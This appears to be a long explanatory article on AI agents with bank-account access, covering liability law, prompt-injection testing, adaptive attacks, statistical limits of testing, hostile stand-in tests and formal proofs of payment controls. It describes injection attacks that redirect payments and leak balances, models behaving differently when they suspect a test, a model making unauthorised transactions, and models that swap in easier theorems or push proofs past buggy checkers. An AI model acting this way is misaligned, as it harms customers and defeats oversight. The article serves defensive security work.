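The firms gave safety as their reason. A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that access with customers' credentials was "not safe", according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Banks also have a commercial motive. Agents could move idle balances from accounts paying about 0.1% to others paying 3.3% or more, and the National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. The reports behind the October coverage do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

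A few weeks earlier, on 22 September, other banks (ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest) had published common principles for agents that shop and pay. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), these banks want customers to have choice and control, and warn that it is unclear who is liable when something goes wrong.

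Giving an outside agent its own identity and limited powers would be safer. In ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), Theo Wasserberg of the fintech company Embat recommends copying corporate banking, where businesses let others use their accounts under mandates with limits, dual approvals and a record of who authorised what. American Banker reports that the US broker Robinhood already keeps an agent's money in a separate account with hard spending limits and an off switch, though Robinhood's terms leave the risk with the customer. The separate account caps the loss at the amount the customer put in, but it doesn't prevent a wrongful payment.

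### What the contracts claim

The banks' new terms mostly put losses on the customer. Under JPMorgan's updated agreement, effective 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, according to the National Law Review. Wells Fargo tells customers in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that it may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. The full terms also require customers to keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's authority, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. Citigroup followed in November by making customers responsible for what outside agents do, even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The change does not cover Citigroup's own AI tools.

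These terms state the banks' position, which a court need not accept in full. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* notes that contractual warnings do not automatically make customers responsible for every loss. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers.

### What the law settles

Regulation E, which implements that act, protects consumers against unauthorised transfers. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's authority has ended. Access devices include PINs and other means of starting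 a transfer, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interpretation in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*.

This favours the banks when an outside agent does more than the customer asked. In the CFPB's (2016) example, a consumer gives an access device to a family member or co-worker, who then exceeds the authority granted. The consumer is fully liable until they notify the bank. But that interpretation was written with people in mind, and it does not settle whether software, or the company running it, counts as a "person".

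The answer is even less clear when a thief takes over the agent or steals the password from the company that runs it. The customer gave access to the agent, not to the thief, and the CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. A bank would reply that the customer created the risk by sharing the password. The National Law Review reports that regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

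Under EU law, authorisation of a payment depends on the customer's consent. The Council of the EU's text, which keeps the main principles of the current directive, requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, and valid authentication is not necessarily enough to prove it. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if their credentials were stolen, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. Whether giving a password to an AI agent counts as gross negligence is unsettled.

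The EU also gives outside agents a lawful way to make payments that the US banks do not offer. A licensed payment initiation provider can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. It must identify itself to the bank each time and may not change the amount or the payee. A bank can refuse it access only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. A company that wants its agent to pay from European accounts could get this licence or work with a firm that has one.

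| What happens | US Regulation E | The EU's agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own agent exceeds its instructions | Probably the customer's loss until the customer notifies the bank | Depends on consent and on whether sharing the password was grossly negligent |
| A thief takes over the customer's agent | Disputed | The bank's loss, apart from up to €50, unless the customer was grossly negligent or fraudulent |
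| The bank's own agent pays without the customer's approval | Probably the bank's loss, since customers are not liable for wrongful transfers by bank employees | The bank's loss |
| A fraudster posing as the bank persuades the customer to approve a payment | Usually the customer's loss, because the customer started the transfer | The bank's loss, if the customer promptly tells the bank and the police and was not grossly negligent |

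The last row covers the customer who moved £3,000 to a "safe account" after a fraudulent call. The payment satisfied the matching rule, but the bank would owe a refund under the new EU regulation if the caller had used a channel that appeared to be the bank's own. The Paypers notes that the customer would not have that right if the caller had posed as a police officer or an investment adviser.

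## What tests with hostile messages can show

A bank can check its controls by attacking a copy of its assistant. Testers send the copy hostile messages, or plant hostile text in material it will read, and then look for transfers that nobody authorised. One such transfer disproves the bank's claim. A test that finds none is harder to interpret, because its value depends on who wrote the messages, how many they tried and what they counted as a successful attack.

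### A simulated bank account

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the public benchmark on which researchers tested CaMeL and FIDES, is a good example of how these tests work. It simulates four settings, including online banking. The bank account exists only as data in a program, and the agent has 11 tools that read or change it.

Each of the 16 legitimate banking tasks includes the tool calls that a correct solution needs and a short program that checks whether the agent completed the task. There are also nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases.

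In each case, the software plants the attacker's instruction in data that the agent must read for its task and that a stranger could plausibly have written. The agent then works on the user's request. Afterwards, another short program checks the account. The attack succeeded if the attacker has the money, whatever the agent told the user. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed checks instead of a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent could also hijack the judge.

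Tests with hostile messages produce three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met (the attack success rate). An agent that refuses everything would score perfectly on the last figure and fail the other two. A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent was not capable enough to do what the attacker wanted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo rules this out by giving the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request.

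The invented bank would need its own version of this test. Its payment assistant can create drafts but cannot release them. If the test counted only completed transfers and the simulated customer never approved anything, the result would be zero however badly the model performed. The bank should count false drafts and unauthorised transfers separately. It should also test more attacker goals, such as changing a saved payee, raising a limit or writing a ticket that misleads a clerk.

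The tests should cover every place where customer input can enter, because a model that ignores instructions in payment references may still follow them in an attachment. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models across two attack surfaces for this reason.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks has a weakness because it was written before the defence existed, whereas a thief can study a particular bank's defence before attacking it. Tests that imitate this are called adaptive, and they have produced very different results.

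In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, each designed either to make the model resist hostile text or to detect such text. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in the strongest tests, full knowledge of the defence. Their automated attacks proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants.

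Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that relied on instructions and markers in the model's input had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the adaptive search got past both over 95% of the time. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injection rose from 2% to 96%. The best of four filters meant to detect hostile text let through 71% of it. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

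These percentages come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. But they show that a defence can keep the attack success rate near zero on a fixed set of attacks and still offer almost no protection against an attacker who prepares.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect injection attempts against 13 models. Participants controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email. They could read the conversation that came before it and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened.

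Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes against every model grew roughly in line with attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

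Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because real attackers seldom know so much about the conversation. This applies only partly to banks, where an attacker can open an account and learn how the assistant behaves before targeting another customer. The customer may also be the attacker. The contest did not cover this case, but an earlier one, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), included attacks through direct chat.

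### A defence outside the model

None of the 12 broken defences resembled a payment service that refuses unapproved payments. Adaptive tests of controls outside the model are rare, and the available evidence is encouraging but limited.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Ordinary software does this, but a language model writes the permissions and can widen them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that model. The researchers ran the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings against every attacker goal, and repeated everything three times.

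| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. It did better in banking, but only by about eight successes to four, with 216 attacked runs (eight tasks, nine goals and three runs). Narisetty and colleagues do not treat this difference as a real bypass. They also suspect that tailoring the attack to the permission-writing model made it less persuasive to the agent, in which case the low figures partly reflect a weak attack. They used a single attack template and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

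The agent scored zero on email and calendar tasks even without a defence, because it read the planted instructions but answered only the user's question. A bank that had tested only with Progent switched on might have credited Progent with the result, so every test of a control needs a matching run without it.

The protection also reduced the average share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, though the share stayed at 31.9% in banking. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

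### How much 3,000 clean trials are worth

Suppose the invented bank's testers send 3,000 hostile messages and none succeeds. If each message has the same probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the bank can say with 95% confidence that at most one hostile message in 1,000 succeeds. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that.

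Whether one in 1,000 is good enough depends on volume. Say the bank's customers and their correspondents send the payment assistant 200,000 messages a day, of which one in 10,000 is hostile. That makes 20 hostile messages a day and 7,300 a year. For *k* attempts, the formula for at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives these results:

| Success rate per hostile message | Clean trials needed to support it | Chance of a success in 30 days | Chance of a success in a year |
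|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |

At a success rate of one in 1,000, the bank should expect about seven successes a year. If each success is a transfer, that means about seven wrongful payments. If each is only a false draft, the customer still has to approve it before any money leaves. In AlZomai's experiment, the volunteers missed about a fifth of the substituted accounts. At that rate, the bank would make one or two wrongful payments a year.

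Automated testing makes 300,000 trials practical, and perhaps three million, but extremely low failure rates would take too long to verify. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants met this limit long before anyone tested language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered failure rates of about one in a billion hours. By the formula above, supporting such a rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also examined the usual workaround, which is to run several independently written programs and multiply their small failure rates. This works only if the programs fail independently, which is just as infeasible to show by testing. A bank that multiplies the failure rates of a model and a filter also assumes that the two fail independently.

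Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a system has run for some period without failures, the odds that it will run equally long again without one are about even. A bank whose only evidence is one year without failures can therefore be only about 50% confident that the next year will be free of them too. Higher confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

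### Why the bound fails against a thief

Both papers dealt with accidents, but thieves search for the input most likely to cause a failure. This breaks the 3/*n* bound's assumption that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

Let *w*(*m*) be the share of message *m* among those the testers send, and *p*(*m*) the probability that it succeeds. The test measures an average:

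*p*_test = Σ *w*(*m*) *p*(*m*).

An attacker looks for the message *m* with the highest chance of success, *p*(*m*). Suppose one message in a million always works and the rest never do. Testers who draw 3,000 messages at random have a 99.7% chance of finding none that work. Their bound of one in 1,000 on the average success rate is then correct, but an attacker who finds a working message succeeds every time.

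The jump from 1% to over 95% in Nasr and colleagues' experiments is this difference between an average and a maximum, because only the choice of input changed between the two measurements. They conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can at best fail to break it.

Attackers can also reuse what they find, so successes come in clusters. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A thief with a payment reference that works half the time could send it with one cent to each of 100,000 of the bank's customers for €1,000. The formula for repeated attempts treats the risk to each customer as independent, but the customers all share the same weakness, so the bank may go from no incidents to thousands in one afternoon.

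Better attackers would help the bank more than additional random trials. The bank can give its testers the design of the defence, pay them for each success, and report how long they tried and what they knew. A result such as "ten specialists with full documentation found nothing in three weeks" has no confidence interval, but it is better evidence of whether the defence would stop a determined thief than a test with 3,000 messages from an old list.

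### What developers report for current models

The companies that build the models publish results from their own attack tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Attacks now succeed much less often in these reports. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections from the company's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. It withstood 99.99% of attempts by users to override the developer's instructions.

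Figures for repeated attempts are less comfortable.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63.0% after 100 |
| Anthropic's February 2026 release, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| The same release, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 27.0% after 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not given | 8.5% after 15 |

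The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the figures for the February release come from VentureBeat, and the last two rows come from OpenAI. The tests differ, so only the two OpenAI models can be compared directly.

The formula for repeated attempts does not fit these numbers well. From a success rate of 4.7% per attempt, it predicts 38% after 10 attempts, close to the observed 33.6%, but 99% after 100, far above the observed 63%. Differences in difficulty between scenarios would explain this. If attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, the average success rate climbs fast and then levels off. A bank would want to know which kind its own payment tasks are, but it cannot learn this from an average over coding, browsing and office work.

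A model that resists 99.79% of attacks is a practical improvement, because fewer false drafts reach customers and the controls outside the model have less to stop. It may still not be safe enough. If the invented bank's attackers were as capable as OpenAI's automated one, 0.21% of its 7,300 hostile messages would succeed, or about 15 a year. Few of a bank's attackers will be that capable, but the published rates may also overstate the model's resistance.

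One reason is that both OpenAI tests use attacks similar to those the model was trained against or those others had already tried. OpenAI trains the model against automated attacks developed with the same approach as those in its internal test. The 8.5% figure comes from 1,810 attacks collected in contests in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. These attacks are a fixed set by the standard of Nasr and colleagues.

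Resistance to hostile messages can also rise or fall between model versions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Anthropic then described the next version, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on an external injection benchmark. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model ignore its safety rules. The bank therefore has to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

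Recent models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both Claude models released in November 2026 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured rate of successful attacks will be too low, and running more of the same tests will not correct the error.

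A model can also make a wrongful payment without any attacker. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and in 4.3% when its instructions told it when to ask for the user's approval. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 38.0% and 7.4%. These tasks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary customers should see far lower rates. But even with the added instruction, the model still had to decide whether to ask for approval and sometimes got it wrong, while the payment service's own approval step does not depend on the model's decision.

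### Replacing the model with a hostile stand-in

Testers can avoid having to predict the model's behavior by replacing it with a short script that sends whatever tool calls they choose, using the agent's real credential in a copy of the bank's systems. The script simulates a model that an attacker has completely taken over. Because it makes the forbidden request every time, testers don't need to find a hostile message that would trigger it.

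This tests the reference monitor directly. For the payment assistant, a first set of cases might be:

| What the stand-in does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Asks for the release of a draft that nobody has approved | Refusal |
| Waits for approval of £40 to the account ending 2048, then changes the account to 9317 | Refusal |
| Asks for the release of an approved draft twice | One payment |
| Requests a refund | Refusal |
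| Raises a payment limit or edits a saved payee | Refusal |
| Contacts the ledger directly | No connection |
| Asks for the release of an approved, unchanged draft | Payment of £40 to the account ending 2048 |

The last row tests a legitimate payment because a broken test system also refuses everything. If that payment fails too, the refusals don't show that the controls work. Testers should also check the ledger after each case instead of relying on the error message, since software can report a refusal after sending the money.

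Testers can also switch off the comparison between draft and approval in the test system. The case with the changed account should then result in a payment to 9317. If the request is still refused, something else was blocking it, and the original test did not show whether the comparison works.

These tests need far fewer repetitions than tests of the model. Ordinary software that refuses a request will refuse it again in the same state, so the 3/*n* bound is unsuitable here, and auditors have conventions for how often to test an automated control. The remaining risk lies in requests nobody tried and states nobody set up, such as two release requests arriving within the same millisecond. An SMT solver can check the access rules against all requests at once, so testers can concentrate on timing, error handling and differences between the test system and the live one.

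A stand-in is also the best way to find false assumptions about permissions. The engineers may believe that the read-only assistant's credential cannot reach the refund system. A script that tries every address on the bank's internal network with that credential will soon show whether they are right, whereas a real model might run for years without sending a request there.

### Paired runs

The stand-in tests check whether the monitor blocks known commands, but they can miss a transfer that another system later makes on the assistant's behalf. Paired runs are designed to find such transfers. They test noninterference by changing only the message between runs.

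For the read-only assistant, testers save the complete state of the test bank, including balances, waiting tickets and the clock, and start two copies from it. One copy receives a question about opening hours, and the other a complaint about a £20 fee. Simulated staff and customers follow the same script in both. The testers then move both clocks forward by several days, so that overnight programs run and payments fall due, and compare all the transfers in the two copies.

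A standing order for rent appears in both lists, so the test does not flag it. But if the assistant can still write to the old ticket queue, the second copy's list may also contain a £20 refund, because the back-office workflow found the ticket and paid it. The testers can detect this without knowing that the workflow exists, as long as the test bank includes it. Developers often replace distant systems with dummies that accept every message and do nothing, and with a dummy workflow the two lists would match.

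The model's randomness complicates the comparison. If a message leads to a transfer once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Combining the two methods removes this problem. Testers replace the model in both copies with a stand-in that does nothing in one copy and opens a ticket in every category in the other. Any difference between the copies then appears reliably. The stand-in can cover every category but not every possible text, so testers may still miss a workflow that reacts to particular words in a ticket.

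The payment assistant needs a different comparison because its customers' messages are supposed to affect payments. Testers can first simulate a customer who approves nothing. The transfers should be identical whatever the messages contain. In further runs, the customer approves exactly one draft, for £40 to the plumber's account. Hostile text may delay or prevent that payment, but if any copy shows a different payee, a different amount or a second payment, the bank has found a violation of the matching rule and can use the recorded run to reproduce it.

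## What a proof about the system's design can show

Testers see only some of what the model might write, however many hostile messages they send. A proof can cover all of it. It allows the model to request anything at any time, like the hostile stand-in in the tests, and shows that the software around the model still keeps the bank's claim true. Because the proof assumes nothing about how the model behaves, it remains valid when the bank changes models.

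### A short proof for the payment assistant

The claim to prove is the matching rule, under which every transfer has its own earlier authorisation from the customer for the same payee and amount. The argument needs three facts about the bank's software:

- Only the payment service can write to the ledger.
- The payment service writes a transfer only when it has a valid, unused authorisation for the same payee and amount, and it marks that authorisation as used in the same step.
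- The agent cannot create a valid authorisation, because this takes a secret key that only the customer's phone and the payment service hold.

It follows that nothing the agent outputs is enough to move money. To show this step by step, let *A* be the set of authorisations that customers have given, *U* the ones the payment service has used, and *T* the transfers it has made. The property to maintain is:

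*U* ⊆ *A*, and *T* and *U* pair off one to one, with the same payee and amount in each pair.

At the start *T* and *U* are empty, so the property holds. After that, only three kinds of event matter. The agent may create, change or delete drafts, but it has no access to the ledger or the key, so *A*, *T* and *U* stay the same. A customer's approval adds an authorisation to *A*, which cannot break the property. When the payment service releases a draft, it adds one transfer to *T* and one matching authorisation to *U*, which was already in *A* but not yet in *U*. Every event preserves the property, so it holds after any number of events in any order.

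Attempting even a short proof like this can expose mistakes. Suppose the payment service checks that an authorisation is unused and marks it as used a moment later. Two simultaneous requests can then both pass the check, and the bank pays twice on one approval. The argument about releases no longer holds, so the bank finds the flaw without having to send two test requests within a millisecond of each other.

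Refunds need no customer approval, so the proof fails for them unless the bank excludes them from its claim or counts single-use refund tokens as authorisations.

### From the proof to the running bank

The proof is about a mathematical description of the bank. It supports a claim about the bank that customers use only if five premises are true:

1. The formal statement means what the bank claims.
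2. The proof is valid.
3. The bank runs the system that the proof describes.
4. The assumptions about hardware, cryptography, staff and identity checks hold.
5. Nothing relevant has changed since.

A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. If the statement identifies payees by name instead of account number, the proof can succeed even though a payment meant for a plumber goes to a thief. AI has made proofs much easier to write, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that the hard part will become correctly defining what the software should do. Models can also make this problem worse. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that they sometimes replace a theorem with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent.

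The property above takes one line, however long its proof is, so people who had no part in the proof can read it and compare it with the bank's claim. They can also test it on logs where they already know the right result. It should fail on a log in which one approval is used for two payments, and hold on a log in which an approved £40 goes to the right account.

Writing the rule down is useful in itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. It found eight when it had to infer the rule that the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. However, the researchers already knew which rule each bug broke, and a bank would not.

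People usually check that a proof is valid by writing it for a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which a small core program, the kernel, must accept every step. But kernels can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a nearly century-old claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* Lean's release notes (2026) explain that the kernel's bug would have let someone prove any statement, and that a proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

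According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report on 28 July. Less than two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another nonsensical proof that Lean accepted, this time because of a bug outside the kernel.

An honest mathematician is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but a model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof might, so a bank should be stricter with proofs that models write. A good example is the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which has 17 million lines and which no person has read in full. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that nanoda and a second independent checker both accepted the whole proof, and that by then both checkers had been formally proved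 unable to accept a false proof. A proof about a payment service would be far shorter, so running several checkers on it would be practical.

A valid proof about a design may not hold for the running program, because engineers may have implemented the design incorrectly or the compiler may have introduced an error. The bank can avoid much of this risk by proving properties of the program itself, ideally of its compiled form. It can also have someone rebuild the program from the proved source on an isolated machine and compare the result with what the servers run. Checkers of the Riemann proof did something similar, and the independent rebuild was identical to the original proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

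That comparison relies on the servers correctly reporting which program they run. Many servers use a security chip for this, but these chips can also have flaws. Help Net Security reports one in Caliptra, a design for such chips, that could have let a chip run unverified firmware. The bank should therefore still run the hostile stand-in against a copy of the live configuration. If that copy makes a payment that the proof rules out, the proof does not describe the system the bank runs.

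The proof depends on some assumptions that no proof about software can establish. To show that the agent cannot create an authorisation, it assumes that nobody can forge the code the phone computes, that the key stays secret, and that the phone belongs to the customer. A thief who persuades call-centre staff to register a new phone gets a genuine key, so every later theft has a matching authorisation and the proof remains valid. The proof also assumes that only the payment service writes to the ledger, which is false if an administrator can edit the ledger's database directly.

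The bank can at least list such assumptions, as the Ethereum Foundation did when it reviewed a published claim to have verified SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The review lists what the proofs assume and what they establish, beginning with the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. SP1's developers had themselves disclosed some unusual assumptions, including that the system's memory behaves consistently. The bank needs separate evidence for each assumption about the payment assistant, such as records of phone registrations or a list of everyone with access to the ledger's database.

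Finally, a proof applies to a specific version of the payment service, so a proof about the version that ran in March may not hold for the one installed in June. The Ethereum Foundation's review identifies the exact version of the code it examined, which makes later changes easy to detect. A bank can also run the proof checker on every new version and block the release if the proof fails. This catches code changes that break the proof, but not changes to its assumptions, such as a new group of staff gaining access to the ledger. The bank needs ordinary change control for those.

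### What recent proofs about agents cover

In 2026 researchers also proved theorems about agents as a whole. These theorems could support a stronger claim than the matching rule does, but only for a system that meets their conditions.

Garby and colleagues wrote their agent Randori in LLMbda, a small programming language that labels every value. They proved in Lean that noninterference holds for every LLMbda program, including those a model writes while the agent is running. Noninterference was hard to define because models are random and programs may never finish.

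Suppose two runs start with inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts. Let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that the first and the second run end in the trusted result *q*. The theorem states that some *ω*, whose values add up to at most 1, satisfies

*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every *q*.

If both runs always finish, the values of *μ* and *ν* each add up to 1, so both equal *ω* and the untrusted text has no effect on the trusted results. If the runs sometimes fail to finish, the distance between *μ* and *ν* is at most the average of their chances of not finishing. A hostile invoice may therefore be able to stop the agent, but it cannot otherwise change a result labeled "trusted".

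A theorem of this kind excludes flaws that tests would probably miss. Garby and colleagues found such a flaw in CaMeL, which labels a variable as secret only if the program runs the step that changes it. An attacker can exploit this by making the program skip that step when the secret has a certain value. In their example, the agent emails the attacker only if the customer's balance exceeds some threshold, but no label shows that the email depends on the balance. Testers would have to think of this trick to catch it, whereas the theorem rules it out for all LLMbda programs.

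Garby and colleagues also proved that the interpreter that calls the model produces each outcome with the probability the theory assigns to it, provided that the model's answers follow the assumed distribution. This brings the proof closer to the running system, but the tools and data sources have to be part of the LLMbda program, and a bank's ledger and payment service would be outside it.

Endorsement is the more serious limit for payments. Another theorem shows that secrets stay protected even when a program endorses untrusted data, but there is no such guarantee for integrity, the property that matters when money moves. Once a program has endorsed an account number from an invoice, the proof no longer covers who gets paid.

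Noninterference is also too strict for many useful agents. A user may want an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, but noninterference forbids this because it lets strangers influence what the assistant discloses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker can use it to distinguish two secrets only when some input to the reference agent would also distinguish them. Sending the calendar meets this definition, but adding a password-reset code to the message does not, because the reference agent would never send one.

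Dongol's main theorem, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle, applies to a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool hostile text could make the agent call, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Under the theorem's assumptions, every plan is then relatively secure against attackers who see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem assumes that each piece of hostile text triggers only one call at a time, and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its decision to obey cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's refusals. It also needs seven assumptions about the deployment, for example that the model reaches its tools only through the monitor.

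A payment assistant could not work under such a monitor, because it would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened an invoice. Dongol's analysis of approvals is more useful to a bank. In one design, the user's approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. Hostile text can then make the agent send a secret first, which uses up the approval and blocks the message the user wanted. In the other design, the approval covers one exact message. Dongol proved that every approved message then goes out and nothing else does, as long as the model does not obey hostile text forever.

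With "message" replaced by "payment", this is very close to the matching rule, and it supports the same design as dynamic linking. But the bank cannot cite the theorem as evidence about transfers, because it concerns leaks. Dongol explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, which is how an unauthorised payment would normally work. Someone would have to adapt the definitions and prove the result again. That may not take long, since Claude helped write the 31,600 lines of Isabelle for the original, but people still had to compare the definitions and theorems with what the paper states.

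Some controls have only a probability of working, such as a filter that detects hostile invoices. Suppose the filter misses 10% of them and the model obeys 10%. Multiplying gives a 1% chance that both fail, but if the same invoices fool both, the chance is 10%. Without knowledge of how the failures are related, the only safe bounds are

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ min(P(*A*), P(*B*)) and P(*A* or *B*) ≤ P(*A*) + P(*B*).

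*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to long chains of actions. Calculating the exact value of the highest risk of breaking a policy that is consistent with the known failure rates takes too long, so the paper's method calculates a proven upper bound on that risk. A monitor that blocks every action whose upper bound exceeds the bank's limit therefore never underestimates the risk, though it may block some harmless actions. On two sets of agent tasks, the calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

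The paper assumes that attackers cannot change the failure rates, and its guarantee holds only if that is true. Adaptive attackers can change them, as Nasr and colleagues showed for filters, so a bank should use this method for accidental errors and not for deliberate theft. The bound can also approach 100% as an agent takes more steps, and the monitor then blocks everything. The payment service avoids both problems because its authorisation check has no failure rate to estimate.

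### What proofs cost

For a long time, the main reason not to prove anything about ordinary software was the amount of work it took. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core that controls what every other program may access. In 2009 its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that this took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the size of the code as 8,700 lines. At that rate, an expert would need a little over a year to verify 500 lines of code for releasing payments.

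The seL4 developers also stated that their proof assumed the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on one type of processor, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct there. A bank that ran its payment service on seL4 could rely on the separation between programs, but it would still have to prove the matching rule for the payment service.

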